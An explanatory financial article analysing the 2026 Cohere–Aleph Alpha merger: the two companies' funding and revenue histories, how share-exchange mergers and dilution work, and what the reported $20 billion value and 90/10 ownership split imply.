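# The Cohere–Aleph Alpha merger agreement: terms and valuation

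## The two companies before the deal, and how a share merger is priced

Cohere, an AI company based in Toronto, and Aleph Alpha, a smaller one based in Heidelberg, signed a definitive agreement on 16 September 2026 to combine under the Cohere name. A definitive agreement is the binding contract for a merger, signed after the plan is announced and before the deal takes effect. The price is uncertain. The companies did not disclose one when they announced their plan in April, according to Mukherjee and Ersen of Reuters. The often-repeated value of about $20 billion comes from the German business newspaper Handelsblatt. Aleph Alpha's owners are to receive shares in a company that is not listed on a stock exchange, so those shares have no public market price.

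Both companies sell sovereign AI, meaning AI that a government or company can run under its own control and its own country's laws, without depending on a foreign provider. By early 2026, the condition of the two businesses was very different.

### Cohere

Aidan Gomez, Ivan Zhang and Nick Frosst founded Cohere in 2019. Gomez had been a researcher at Google and had co-written the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's large language models (systems trained on large amounts of text to read and produce language). Hemmadi (2026), in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to merge in sovereign AI push*, counts Cohere among the handful of firms in the world that build such models from scratch.

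Cohere has almost no consumer business. Companies and public bodies pay to use its models over the internet or have Cohere install them on servers the customer controls, an option that is important to banks and defence contractors. Cohere also sells North, a platform for building AI agents, which are programs that carry out office tasks for a user. The Logic (2025) reported that Cohere had 450 staff in August 2025. That month, Cohere opened North to all customers after building custom versions for a few large ones, such as the Royal Bank of Canada and the telecoms company Bell.

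Investors valued Cohere three times in the two years before the deal. In July 2024, it raised $500 million at a valuation of $5.5 billion. The Decoder's *Cohere raises $500 million at a $5.5 billion valuation* (2024) described this as ambitious for a company with annualised revenue of $35 million that March. In August 2025, Cohere raised another $500 million at a valuation of $6.8 billion. Its annualised revenue had just passed $100 million, according to BetaKit's *Cohere secures $500 million USD at $6.8-billion valuation*. A month later, the Business Development Bank of Canada and Nexxus Capital Management invested a further $100 million at a valuation of about $7 billion, as Bloomberg reported in *Nvidia-Backed Cohere Valued at $7 Billion as Capital Flows In* (2025).

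Cohere's latest revenue figure before the deal was about $240 million of annual recurring revenue for 2025, above its target of $200 million. The figure comes from a memo that Cohere sent to investors in February 2026 and that CNBC obtained. Cohere declined to comment, according to BetaKit's article *Cohere reportedly soars past revenue target, with $240-million USD ARR*.

Annual recurring revenue is easy to misread. A company takes the subscription and contract income it is earning at one moment and scales it up to a year, so for a fast-growing firm the figure runs well ahead of what customers actually paid over the past twelve months. Deutscher (2026), in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*, writes that Cohere's revenue "reached $240 million last year", which is a stronger claim than the memo supports. The same memo gave growth of more than 50 per cent a quarter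 throughout 2025. If recurring revenue grew at that pace and ended the year at $240 million, it started the year near $47 million, and the revenue Cohere earned across the four quarters was about $120 million, or half the headline. (This is a rough reconstruction, though it does fit the $100 million that Cohere had just passed in August.)

Cohere's valuation had been falling relative to its revenue. Investors paid about 157 times annualised revenue in July 2024 and about 68 times in August 2025, and $7 billion is 29 times the $240 million that Cohere reached by the end of 2025. Over that period, sales grew nearly sevenfold while the valuation rose by little more than a quarter. The $7 billion figure was probably out of date by the spring of 2026, and Cohere could have been valued more highly even without a merger. The company was still losing money, though. Gomez had said in October 2025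 that he was aiming for profitability by 2029 and that a stock-market listing might come "soon".

### Aleph Alpha

Jonas Andrulis and Samuel Weinbach founded Aleph Alpha, also in 2019. In April 2022 the company released Luminous, a model that handled text and images in five languages. When ChatGPT appeared seven months later, German politicians and industrialists began looking for a domestic alternative. *This German startup is Europe's best hope for developing AI advancement* (Bergen, 2024) quotes the company's first investor, Ludwig Ensthaler, as saying, "That attention needed a target." Aleph Alpha had around 60 employees at the time of its big financing round.

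Aleph Alpha announced in November 2023 that it had raised more than 500 million US dollars. The lead investors were Bosch Ventures, an AI research park in Heilbronn called Ipai, and Schwarz Group, the retail group behind the Lidl and Kaufland supermarkets. Bloomberg's *Schwarz, Bosch Invest in AI Startup Aleph Alpha* (2023), citing Handelsblatt, gave the total as €466 million. Bergen later found that only €110 million of this was equity, or payment for shares, and that €300 million was a ten-year research grant from the Dieter Schwarz Foundation, which the owner of Schwarz Group had set up. The rest, about €56 million by subtraction, was revenue that the investors guaranteed.

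So less than a quarter of the headline sum bought shares, which is why published funding totals for Aleph Alpha differ so widely. Hemmadi, using the PitchBook database, puts the total at about $520 million, while Deutscher puts venture funding at about $126 million. The lower number is closer to the company's own accounts. Its group balance sheet for the end of 2025, *Konzernbilanz zum 31. Dezember 2025*, shows a capital reserve of €142.8 million, which is the amount its owners have paid in beyond the face value of their shares.

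Aleph Alpha's value is harder to establish. The Next Web's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce merger in Berlin* gives a valuation of around €2.7 billion after the 2023 round but names no source. Bergen reported in September 2024 that Aleph Alpha had never disclosed a valuation. Its board chair, Andre Retterath, said the deal's unusual structure made one difficult to calculate.

Estimates from Aleph Alpha's shareholdings and its balance sheet are both far below the €2.7 billion. Schwarz Group and Bosch, which invested in the 2023 round, together held about 20 per cent of the company in January 2026. If they bought those shares in that round, they paid at most €110 million for them, and the whole company was worth at most €550 million. During 2025, Aleph Alpha's share capital rose by €405 and its capital reserve by €4.252 million. The new shares had a face value of €1 each, so there were 405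 of them. If the €4.252 million was the price paid for them, each cost about €10,500, and all 57,977 shares at that price come to about €609 million.

No one has published either calculation as a valuation. Schwarz may have bought part of its stake from earlier owners, and the shares issued in 2025 may have carried a price agreed years before. The grant and the guarantees could also be counted as part of what the investors gave for their fifth of the company. Counting all €466 million that way values the company at €2.3 billion, much nearer to The Next Web's figure. But a research grant is not a purchase of shares, and €2.7 billion looks too high for what a buyer would have paid for Aleph Alpha's equity.

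Aleph Alpha's sales at the time did not support a high price either. It had projected €5.9 million for 2023 but took in just under €1 million, according to documents Bloomberg saw. In late summer 2024, it stopped competing to build the most capable general models. Its new main product was PhariaAI, software that let companies and public offices use AI models from any maker, including Aleph Alpha's rivals. "Just having an European LLM is not sufficient as a business model," Andrulis told Bergen. But the company kept a research arm and continued to make small, specialised language models.

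Sales grew after the retreat. The group accounts show revenue of €31.0 million for 2024, well above the €20 million promised to investors, and €41.5 million for 2025, well below the promised €70 million. Costs grew faster. Wages and salaries rose from €11.5 million to €27.7 million in a single year, and the net loss grew from €2.1 million to €34.1 million. Aleph Alpha ended 2025 with €67.8 million in the bank, €25 million less than a year before. That was enough for two to three more years at that rate, so the company did not have to sell itself within months.

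Reto Spörri, who had run Lidl's online business, joined Andrulis as co-chief executive of Aleph Alpha in August 2025. Andrulis gave up the post in October, and Ilhan Scheer, formerly of the consultancy Accenture, became co-chief executive with Spörri. The company offered Andrulis a seat on an advisory board, but early in 2026 he told the Swiss newspaper Neue Zürcher Zeitung that he had left for good. The newspaper reported that he had been forced out, according to The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*. Andrulis would not discuss Schwarz Group's role in his departure. The new management cut about 50 jobs.

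He left as the largest shareholder, with 28 per cent. Schwarz Group had just under 14 per cent in mid-January 2026 and Bosch about 6, according to figures from the magazine Wirtschaftswoche cited in heise online's *Schwarz Group secures more power at Aleph Alpha*. Schwarz then agreed to buy Bosch's shares, subject to regulators' approval, and by April The Decoder described it as owning more than 20 per cent. When they invested, both Schwarz and Bosch had also obtained special rights that gave them more power than their shares alone would, including a veto on certain questions. Schwarz companies were also customers, using Aleph Alpha's software to draft and compare contracts.

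### How a merger paid in shares works

A buyer can pay for a company in cash, in its own shares or in a mixture. Shares are the natural choice for a young company whose stock is worth far more than its cash.

Suppose a bakery chain is worth €80 million and has 8 million shares, so each is worth €10. It wants to merge with a café chain worth €20 million that has 1 million shares, each worth €20. A café share is worth twice as much as a bakery share, so the exchange ratio is two new bakery shares for each café share. The bakery chain creates 2 million new shares and gives them to the café chain's owners in return for the whole café chain. The café chain's former owners now hold 2 million of the 10 million bakery shares, or 20 per cent, and no cash has changed hands.

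The exchange ratio depends on how many shares each company has, so it is not enough on its own to work out how much of the merged company each side's owners will hold. If the café chain had divided itself into 10 million shares worth €2 each, its owners would have received one bakery share for every five of their own, but would still have owned 20 per cent of the merged company.

The split depends only on the two companies' relative values, so the headline price can rise without anyone paying more. If the negotiators instead value the bakery at €160 million and the café at €40 million, the exchange ratio stays at two for one and the café's owners still get 20 per cent, but the press can now report a €200 million company rather than a €100 million one. An inflated price costs the buyer money in a cash deal, but in a share deal the two sides have much less reason to fight over the total than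 over the ratio.

The earlier valuations of Cohere and Aleph Alpha leave a wide range for that ratio. If Cohere is valued at $7 billion and Aleph Alpha at The Next Web's figure of €2.7 billion, roughly $3 billion, Aleph Alpha's owners would be due about 30 per cent of the combined company. If Aleph Alpha is instead valued at €550 million to €609 million, as the shareholdings and the balance sheet suggest, they would be due 8 or 9 per cent.

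### Funding rounds and dilution

A company's total value is better supported when an outside investor pays cash for new shares. The pre-money valuation is what the company is worth just before it receives the cash, and the post-money valuation is that value plus the cash. If the merged bakery has 10 million shares and raises €25 million at a pre-money valuation of €100 million, its post-money valuation is €125 million. The investor pays €10 a share, gets 2.5 million new shares and owns 20 per cent of the company.

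Everyone else's percentage falls, which is called dilution. The café's former owners still have their 2 million shares, but these are now 16 per cent of the total. Their stake is still worth €20 million, because the whole company is now worth €125 million. They lose money only if the new shares are sold for too little. If the investor would accept a pre-money value of no more than €75 million, it would pay €7.50 a share and get a quarter of the company. The café owners' stake would then fall to 15 per cent, worth €15 million.

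Cohere's 2025 round shows why the distinction between pre-money and post-money valuations matters. Mukherjee and Ersen write that the $500 million raised in August brought the valuation to $6.8 billion, so that figure is post-money. The pre-money value was $6.3 billion, and the new investors got a little over 7 per cent of the company. If the September investors paid the same price per share, their $100 million raised the post-money value to $6.9 billion, which rounds to the "about $7 billion" reported in the press. On that reading, Cohere's shares were worth no more in September than in August, and the valuation rose only because the company held more cash.

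Even a valuation from an actual funding round is an extrapolation, because it applies the price of the newest shares to all the others. The newest shares commonly come with extra protection, such as the right to be repaid first if the company is sold for less than investors hoped, so ordinary shares without that protection are worth somewhat less.

### Signing and closing

Signing a definitive agreement binds both companies to carry out the merger, but they remain separate, with separate owners, until closing, when the shares change hands and the companies combine. Before then, they must meet the closing conditions, which typically include approval by shareholders and regulators. Cohere said on the day of signing that the deal still needed final regulatory approvals.

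The companies' values can change during this interval, which can last months. If the bakery and the café have fixed their ratio at two for one and bakery shares then rise from €10 to €15, the café's owners will receive shares worth €30 million for a business the parties had priced at €20 million.

A funding round between signing and closing also affects how ownership is split. Suppose the bakery sells 2.5 million new shares to an investor during that period. If the contract gives the café's owners a fixed 2 million shares, they will end up with 16 per cent. If it gives them a fixed 20 per cent of all shares at closing, the bakery has to issue them 2.625 million shares, diluting its own shareholders and the new investor. Which case applies depends on the contract's wording, and an outsider who knows only the headline percentages cannot work it out.

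## April 2026: the plan announced in Berlin

### The talks

Cohere and Aleph Alpha began discussing a merger early in 2026, according to Handelsblatt, and announced their plan on 24 April. Their governments were also forming closer ties. Canada and Germany announced a Digital Alliance in December 2025, and the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany deepen their collaboration on advanced technologies* (2025) lists large language models among its subjects. On 14 February 2026, during the Munich Security Conference, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, and Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, signed a joint declaration on AI and launched the Sovereign Technology Alliance. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026), the alliance aims to strengthen AI capacity under the two countries' own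 control and reduce their dependence on foreign technology. In *Bridging the Atlantic*, heise online interpreted the agreement as a response to the US government, which was threatening even allies with tariffs on technology.

The declaration was a statement of intent, and the Canadian release mentioned neither Cohere nor Aleph Alpha. If Handelsblatt has the dates right, the companies were already talking when the ministers signed it, so the alliance probably did not start the negotiations. But it gave both governments a reason to want them to succeed.

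Handelsblatt first reported the merger talks late on 9 April, citing sources in government and industry. Burger, Knolle and colleagues at Reuters relayed its report that the talks were advanced, that the new company would have headquarters in both countries, and that the German government was willing to become a key customer. Wildberger told Handelsblatt that a merger would send "a very strong signal". Neither company would confirm the talks. Aleph Alpha told Reuters that partnership discussions were routine in the industry and that it had its own independent strategy, while Cohere pointed the reporters to the Sovereign Technology Alliance.

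According to the Handelsblatt report summarised in heise online's *A political marriage?*, Wildberger's ministry had argued for the deal, and the German government had pressed for some of the development work to take place in Germany. The government also wanted the merged company to run on data centres and cloud services that were under European law and closed to access by other countries. Schwarz Digits, the technology division of Schwarz Group, sells that kind of infrastructure.

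Ottawa's role is harder to judge. *Canada needs global partners on AI to counter hyperscalers, says Joly* (Smith and Hemmadi, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said that the companies were keeping both governments informed and that Cohere would probably be the senior partner. Mélanie Joly, Canada's industry minister, would not discuss the talks because she might have to review a deal under the Investment Canada Act, which covers large or strategically important takeovers of Canadian companies. But she called Cohere "a gem" and said she had told German officials and businesses that she wanted to build a national champion. That week, members of a parliamentary committee asked about the reported deal, and Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, responded on X that the company would always keep its headquarters in Canada.

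The evidence of government influence on the merger is limited. The reports of German pressure come from unnamed sources, and none mentions a government paying for the merger. Schwarz Group was offering money, and heise online judged in *AI Collaboration* that the deal would probably not have happened without Schwarz Group's technology division.

### What the companies announced

Five men stood on stage in Berlin on the morning of 24 April: Solomon, Wildberger, Cohere's chief executive Aidan Gomez, Aleph Alpha's co-founder Samuel Weinbach, and Rolf Schumann, co-chief executive of Schwarz Digits. In a joint press release, the companies called the transaction a "plan to join forces" and promised a company "anchored in Germany and Canada". It would pool engineers and computing power, speed up work on new frontier models (the most capable general models of their day) and sell customised AI to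 governments and regulated industries such as banking, defence, energy and healthcare.

The companies cited a McKinsey forecast that the market for AI services would exceed $1 trillion a year, including nearly $600 billion for sovereign AI. Cohere's recurring revenue and Aleph Alpha's 2025 sales totaled less than $300 million.

The plan needed approval from shareholders and from the authorities, but the companies worded these conditions slightly differently in two published versions. Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026), on the company's website, makes the combination subject to approval "by shareholders as well as competent authorities", so Cohere's own investors might also have had a vote. Cohere and Aleph Alpha's *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026), released through Business Wire, lists only Aleph Alpha's shareholders and the authorities, in a footnote. The second wording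 is probably more exact, because it specifies which shareholders had to approve the deal and agrees with the Canadian Press report in BNN Bloomberg's *Canadian AI firm Cohere to merge with German company Aleph Alpha* (2026). Neither version named the authorities.

Cohere and Aleph Alpha signed the binding contract in September, but much of the press treated the deal as further along in April than it was. Reuters wrote that Cohere had agreed to buy Aleph Alpha, and the Canadian Press that the two had signed a deal. They may well have signed a preliminary document that day, such as a letter of intent, which sets out the main terms before the lawyers draft the full contract. But the release mentions no signed contract, and it refers throughout to a "planned" entity and what the alliance "would" do. Until September, either company could probably have withdrawn, though a preliminary document may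 have barred them from negotiating with anyone else or set a fee for withdrawing.

The companies did not disclose the price, the structure of the transaction or the names of the future management. Newspapers reported a value of about $20 billion and a 90/10 split of the shares the same day. The location of the headquarters was also unclear. Hemmadi reported that the combined company would have its headquarters in Canada and that Cohere said it would stay Canadian-owned, but the company profile at the end of the Business Wire release already described Cohere as "headquartered globally in Toronto, San Francisco, and Germany".

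Cohere's chief financial officer, Francois Chadwick, told Mukherjee and Ersen, "We are bringing Aleph Alpha into Cohere," and added that the two would merge. Gomez promised in Berlin that Aleph Alpha's workforce, then about 200 people at four German sites, would grow inside the larger company.

### Schwarz Group's €500 million

The largest number in the announcement was Schwarz Group's commitment of €500 million, or about $600 million, in "structured financing". Schwarz intended to provide it as lead investor in Cohere's next funding round, its Series E. A lead investor usually puts in the most money and negotiates the price and terms that the others accept. The commitment equaled more than a third of the roughly $1.6 billion that Cohere had previously raised.

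Structured financing has no single legal meaning. Bankers use the phrase for funding on terms more complicated than cash for shares, and it could cover several arrangements here:

- a convertible loan, which Cohere would either repay or turn into shares later, at a price that might depend on a future funding round;
- preferred shares with a guaranteed minimum return, or with the right to get their money back before other owners do;
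- payment in instalments, each released when Cohere reached some target;
- payment partly in services, such as time on Schwarz Group's computers.

The choice affects Cohere's finances and its valuation. In a hypothetical €500 million commitment, an investor buys €200 million of shares, lends €200 million and provides €100 million in cloud credits. The company receives €400 million in cash and has to repay half of it. The investor's stake reflects only the €200 million spent on shares, although the press would report an investment of €500 million. Protective terms can also push up the headline valuation, because an investor who is repaid first may accept a higher price per share.

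Aleph Alpha's 2023 round, in which Schwarz Group was also a lead investor, is a reason for caution, because most of that headline sum did not pay for shares. That does not mean the 2026 commitment had the same make-up. But Reuters' plain statement that Schwarz would "invest $600 million" in the round went further than the companies had. (The dollar figure was itself a conversion. Schwarz Digits' version of the release puts the euros first and marks the dollars as approximate.)

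The merged company was also to offer a sovereign product on STACKIT, Schwarz Group's cloud service, which Schumann and his co-chief executive Christian Müller called the "technical backbone" of the alliance. heise online reported that Schwarz would contribute computing capacity, cloud services and research, and was also investing half a billion euros. This suggests that the services came on top of the money, but the release does not make this clear. The companies did not disclose how much capacity Cohere had to buy, at what price, or whether it could offer the same product on rival clouds.

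Schwarz Group therefore had several interests in the deal. Its stake in Aleph Alpha would turn into Cohere shares, so it would gain from an exchange ratio that favoured Aleph Alpha. As an investor in the Series E, it would want to buy Cohere's new shares cheaply. It was also a customer for the software and owned the STACKIT cloud, so any of the €500 million that Cohere spent on STACKIT would return to Schwarz as revenue. None of this is improper, and large technology companies often invest in their own customers. But Schwarz's other interests make its commitment weaker evidence of what Cohere was worth than the same sum from an investor with no other stake in the outcome.

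The companies also did not disclose whether Schwarz would still invest if the merger failed. *Canadian AI startup Cohere buys Germany's Aleph Alpha to expand in Europe* (Mukherjee, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chadwick said Cohere wanted to close the round in the next few months and declined to give details. Schwarz's final investment was part of that autumn's round.

### Why each side wanted it

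Cohere wanted to win European customers quickly, especially in the public sector. In *Cohere's Aleph Alpha deal sets the stage for a major sovereign AI battle*, Pineau told Hemmadi (2026) that Cohere could have sold to Germans from Toronto, but that it needs engineers in each new market who know the place and can adapt the software to a client's systems. Aleph Alpha had those engineers, along with customers that included the German military. Pineau also saw opportunities in German manufacturing and biotechnology, whereas Cohere's business had come mostly from finance, telecoms and IT. Gomez also cited Aleph Alpha's experience with small language models and European languages, and its access to European authorities.

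Cohere was mainly acquiring people and relationships, and Aleph Alpha's technology seems to have mattered less. Pineau said it was too early to tell whether Cohere would keep the technology, and that the two companies would spend the next few months "digging down into the code". A buyer that wanted the product would normally have settled that question before announcing the deal.

Cohere also had reasons to insist on being the surviving company. At an event in Toronto the previous June, Gomez had said that Cohere was not for sale and that "acquisition is failure". A merger under Cohere's name let it grow in Europe without going back on what he had said.

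Ilhan Scheer, Aleph Alpha's co-chief executive, said that together the companies would be a "real counterweight" for organisations unwilling to leave control of their AI to one provider or one jurisdiction. Aleph Alpha also had financial reasons to merge. It had announced no new outside funding since November 2023, and its losses were growing. It had too little cash to compete with companies spending billions, and its largest remaining backer was ready to invest €500 million in Cohere.

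The merger appealed to the governments because it offered a supplier from outside the United States and China. Solomon said that governments and businesses should not have to choose between "a hyperscaler or hegemon", borrowing a phrase from Prime Minister Mark Carney's speech at Davos. Hyperscalers are the giant cloud companies, most of them American. Wildberger said that Germany needed to take a different path from the US, through partnerships, and he told the press conference that the country needed its own AI development, according to MLex's *Cohere-Aleph Alpha merger 'strong signal for Germany as an AI hub'* (2026).

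Goldman (2026), in *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers*, places the deal alongside similar efforts in France, Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. She cites Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, who argues that such countries need a niche in the AI economy, access to computing power and protection against AI-driven threats, and she describes the merger as an attempt to secure all three. Her description is generous about computing power. STACKIT could supply data centres under German law, but nothing in the April plan gave Cohere a source of chips outside the American and Chinese supply chains, and the American chipmakers Nvidia and AMD were both among Cohere's investors.

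A German official might also ask why a company under Canadian control should count as sovereign for Germany. heise online remarked that the Canadians would clearly be in charge. The parties assured reporters that the company would respect European wishes, but Europe had no standard rules for what makes a supplier sovereign, and the European Commission had not yet proposed its law on cloud and AI services. Where the software runs and whose law applies there can give a customer a good deal of control, even if the supplier is foreign. The customer has less protection if the supplier's owner or strategy changes, a gap the German state later addressed by taking a small stake.

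Germany's promise to be a customer was still vague. On 24 April both governments said they would keep supporting the combined company, but the release contained no German order, and the claim that Germany would be a key customer came from Handelsblatt's sources. Canada had already committed up to 240 million Canadian dollars to Cohere in 2024 to help pay for computing capacity, and its innovation department had recently given Cohere its first significant federal contract.

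### From the plan to the contract

Nearly five months passed between the announcement and the signing, and Cohere kept making other deals in the meantime. In May, the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) published a notice on Cohere's acquisition of Reliant AI. The team it listed included employment, property, data-protection and tax lawyers in its German offices.

In late August the German news service Tagesspiegel Background reported, citing Gomez, that Cohere and Aleph Alpha would soon finalise their merger. The financial site FinanzNachrichten carried the story in *Bericht* (2026), under a headline that described the merger as "kurz vor Abschluss" (close to *Abschluss*). *Abschluss* can mean either the signing of a contract or the completion of a deal, and in this case the next step was signing. Cohere announced the agreed terms on 16 September at ALL IN, an AI conference in Montréal, as Soltys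 (2026) reported in *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha to take on AI giants*. Canada had named Germany the conference's Country of the Year in February.

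## The reported $20 billion value and the 90/10 ownership split

### Who reported what

Newspapers published both figures on 24 April, the day of the Berlin announcement, without attributing either to a named person. The companies' press release, on the Schwarz Digits website, gives the amount of Schwarz Group's commitment but not the price for Aleph Alpha, the exchange ratio or the division of shares.

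Handelsblatt, which broke the news that morning, reported that Cohere's shareholders would get about 90 per cent of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's about 10 per cent. Four other accounts from that day probably rely on its report. Mukherjee and Ersen relayed the split for Reuters before the press conference began, crediting Handelsblatt, as does Hemmadi. Tech.eu's *Aleph Alpha to be acquired by Cohere* credits "German media", and The Next Web gives the percentages without a source.

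The origin of the $20 billion figure is less clear. The Next Web attributes it to Handelsblatt, while BetaKit's *Cohere to acquire Germany's Aleph Alpha in sovereign AI play* and ITPro's *Cohere's Aleph Alpha merger could create a transatlantic sovereign AI powerhouse* attribute it to the Financial Times. The Financial Times' *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree $20bn transatlantic AI tie-up* does describe a deal "valuing the combined group at about $20bn".

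The evidence that the $20 billion valuation came from Handelsblatt is thinner. Mukherjee and Ersen, and Hemmadi, took the split from its report but not the valuation, though $20 billion would have been the more striking number. The investment newsletter hightechinvesting, in *Aleph Alpha & Cohere*, also took the split from Handelsblatt but said the purchase price was undisclosed. Handelsblatt may well have printed a valuation too, but the Financial Times is the better documented origin.

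The Financial Times attributes the exchange ratio to two people familiar with the terms but cites no source for the $20 billion value, which may have come from the same people. Both companies declined to comment on the financial details.

Neither company appears to have confirmed either figure since. When the companies signed the contract in September, Deutscher still called the $20 billion "reported", and Soltys still relied on the Financial Times article from April. Both would presumably have used an official value if the companies had published one that day. Long before then, other outlets had begun presenting the $20 billion without qualification. The Decoder, for example, listed it among the key points of its article.

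### The one-for-nine ratio

The Financial Times reports that Aleph Alpha's shareholders will receive one Cohere share for every nine shares they hold. Taken literally, that ratio would almost certainly not give them a 10 per cent stake.

Aleph Alpha had 57,977 shares at the end of 2025. Exchanging every nine of them for one Cohere share would give the owners about 6,442 Cohere shares. For these to make up a tenth of the total, Cohere's existing shares would have to be nine times as many. Cohere would then have exactly 57,977 shares before the exchange, the same number as Aleph Alpha, and each would be worth about $310,000 if the company is worth $18 billion.

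A start-up that has raised several funding rounds and granted stock to hundreds of employees usually has tens or hundreds of millions of shares. If Cohere had 100 million, a literal one-for-nine exchange would leave Aleph Alpha's owners with less than 0.01% of the company.

The likelier explanation is that the ratio lost something in the retelling. If Aleph Alpha's owners receive one share for every nine that *Cohere's* owners hold, they have one share in every ten, and 1/(1 + 9) is 10 per cent. This matches the Handelsblatt report exactly. (Aleph Alpha could also divide its shares into many more before the exchange, so that the literal ratio worked, but it would need to end up with precisely as many as Cohere.)

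On that reading, the ratio is a second report of the split, from another newspaper that cited two sources, so the 90/10 figure is better supported than the $20 billion value. The two newspapers may still have spoken to the same people, and both may have received a rounded number. If "about 10 per cent" covers anything from 9 to 11 per cent, the value of the stake held by Aleph Alpha's owners could vary by $400 million at a total value of $20 billion.

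### What the figures imply about each company

At the reported $20 billion value, Cohere's owners would hold $18 billion of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's owners $2 billion. Cohere's share is about 2.6 times the $7 billion at which it was last valued, seven months earlier.

Whether Aleph Alpha's value rose or fell depends on which earlier valuation is used. The Next Web puts the company at €2.7 billion, or about $3 billion, after its 2023 round. On that figure, the $2 billion value of its owners' 10% stake is a loss of $1 billion, or a third, even though the merger doubled the two companies' combined value from $10 billion. The Next Web describes the $20 billion as a premium over both companies' last valuations, but by its own figures only Cohere's owners received a premium.

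The €2.7 billion has no known source, however, and the Financial Times reports that investors valued Aleph Alpha at roughly €500 million in the same round. That is close to the estimates of €550 million to €609 million based on Aleph Alpha's shareholdings and its 2025 share issue, though the newspaper could have confused the valuation with the amount raised, which was €466 million by one count. If the valuation was near any of these figures, the merger at least doubled the company's value on paper.

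The table below compares three starting points. It converts euros at $1.20, the rate implied by the companies' press release, but keeps The Next Web's rounded figure of $3 billion. The last column shows the stake Aleph Alpha's owners would have received if the companies had combined at their earlier valuations, with Cohere at $7 billion.

| Earlier value of Aleph Alpha | In dollars | The reported $2 billion as a multiple | Stake at earlier valuations |
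|---|---|---|---|
| €2.7 billion (The Next Web) | about $3 billion | 0.7 | 30% |
| €609 million (price of new shares in 2025) | about $730 million | 2.7 | 9.5% |
| €500 million (Financial Times) | about $600 million | 3.3 | 8% |

The middle row comes closest to the reported deal. If Aleph Alpha was worth about €609 million, the two companies' earlier valuations would have produced roughly a 90/10 split, and both valuations then rose by nearly the same factor. The split therefore needs no special explanation, such as a collapse in Aleph Alpha's value or a political favour to its owners, though this doesn't prove that the negotiators worked this way.

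osna.fm's *Aleph Alpha Joins Cohere to Challenge US Tech Giants* gives a different explanation, citing reports that the split was meant to match the two companies' revenues. hightechinvesting also thinks this likely, but the 2025 figures don't fit. Aleph Alpha had sales of €41.5 million (about $50 million), and Cohere ended the year with $240 million of annual recurring revenue. On that basis, Aleph Alpha contributed 17 per cent of the combined revenue. Cohere would have needed about $450 million for Aleph Alpha's share to be 10 per cent.

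Cohere's actual revenue in 2025 was probably nearer $120 million, which would raise Aleph Alpha's contribution from 17 per cent to almost 30 per cent.

Last year's revenue could not have guided the split, but the negotiators may have used revenue forecasts instead. Cohere's recurring revenue had been growing by more than 50 per cent a quarter, while Aleph Alpha's sales grew by a third in a year. Two more quarters at 50 per cent would have taken Cohere to $540 million by the middle of 2026, and Aleph Alpha's 2025 sales would then be 8 or 9 per cent of the combined total.

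The $20 billion value is about 83 times Cohere's recurring revenue at the end of 2025. This common calculation divides the combined value of both companies by the revenue of only one. Cohere's $18 billion value is 75 times its recurring revenue, and Aleph Alpha's $2 billion value is 40 times its sales. Aleph Alpha's lower multiple is to be expected because it is growing more slowly.

A multiple of 75 times recurring revenue is high even for Cohere. Investors paid about 68 times annualised revenue in August 2025, when the company was less than half the size, and such multiples normally shrink as a business grows. If recurring revenue grew another 50 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, it would have reached $360 million by the end of March, and the multiple would fall to 50.

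In September the French company Mistral, which Soltys groups with Cohere as the only leading AI labs outside the US and China, announced that it had raised €3 billion at a post-money valuation of €21 billion (roughly $25 billion). Investors were therefore willing to pay this sort of price for a supplier of sovereign AI by the autumn, though the round is weak evidence of what they would have paid for Cohere in April.

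### What the $20 billion measures

None of the reports explains what was valued at $20 billion. The two sides had to agree only on their relative values, so they could have settled on a 90/10 split without agreeing that the combined company was worth $20 billion.

The negotiators may still have agreed to value the combined group at $20 billion for the share exchange. The Financial Times described the deal itself as valuing the group, which suggests they did. If so, Aleph Alpha's owners would have sold their company for shares that both sides priced at $2 billion, before any new investor put in money.

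Alternatively, $20 billion may have been the valuation Cohere hoped to get in its Series E. The company was already looking for investors, and the Schwarz Digits version of the release mentions "strong interest" in the round. A figure that bankers were showing investors could easily have reached a reporter as the value of the merger. In that case, nobody had yet bought shares at that valuation, and the most recent price paid for Cohere's shares valued the company at $7 billion.

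At that older price, 90 per cent of the combined company is worth $7 billion and the other 10 per cent is worth $778 million, or about €650 million. That is less than half the headline $2 billion, and close to what Aleph Alpha seems to have been worth on its own.

If the $20 billion was a price for the funding round, the value of the Aleph Alpha owners' share also depends on whether it was pre-money or post-money. Their share would be worth the full $2 billion if it was pre-money, and less if it was post-money. Subtracting Schwarz Group's $600 million from a post-money valuation leaves $19.4 billion for the two businesses, but the round was to be much larger than $600 million. Soltys cites a September Globe and Mail report that Cohere was close to raising $2 billion to $3 billion.

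| What the $20 billion means | Combined company before new cash | Aleph Alpha's 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Value agreed for the exchange, or pre-money value in the round | $20 billion | $2 billion |
| Post-money value, counting only Schwarz Group's $600 million | $19.4 billion | $1.94 billion |
| Post-money value, with $2.5 billion raised | $17.5 billion | $1.75 billion |
| A hoped-for price, with Cohere still worth $7 billion | $7.8 billion | $0.78 billion |

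Even the second row is approximate. According to the Financial Times, Schwarz Group said its $600 million included research funding as well as equity, so only part of the sum would count towards a post-money valuation. The newspaper gives no breakdown, but the research funding makes the commitment look more like Aleph Alpha's 2023 round, whose largest component was a research grant.

The 90/10 split is ambiguous because it leaves no separate share for the Series E investors. It either describes ownership before the round or counts the new investors among Cohere's shareholders. The press release calls the round Cohere's, while BetaKit describes it as a round in the combined company.

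The existing owners' stakes depend on whether the new investment or the merger comes first. Suppose new investors first put $2.5 billion into Cohere, and Aleph Alpha's owners then receive 10 per cent of the combined company at a post-money value of $20 billion. The new investors hold 12.5 per cent and Cohere's earlier shareholders 77.5 per cent. Aleph Alpha's owners hold a stake worth $2 billion, undiluted by the investment. If the merger comes first, the investment dilutes them along with Cohere's shareholders.

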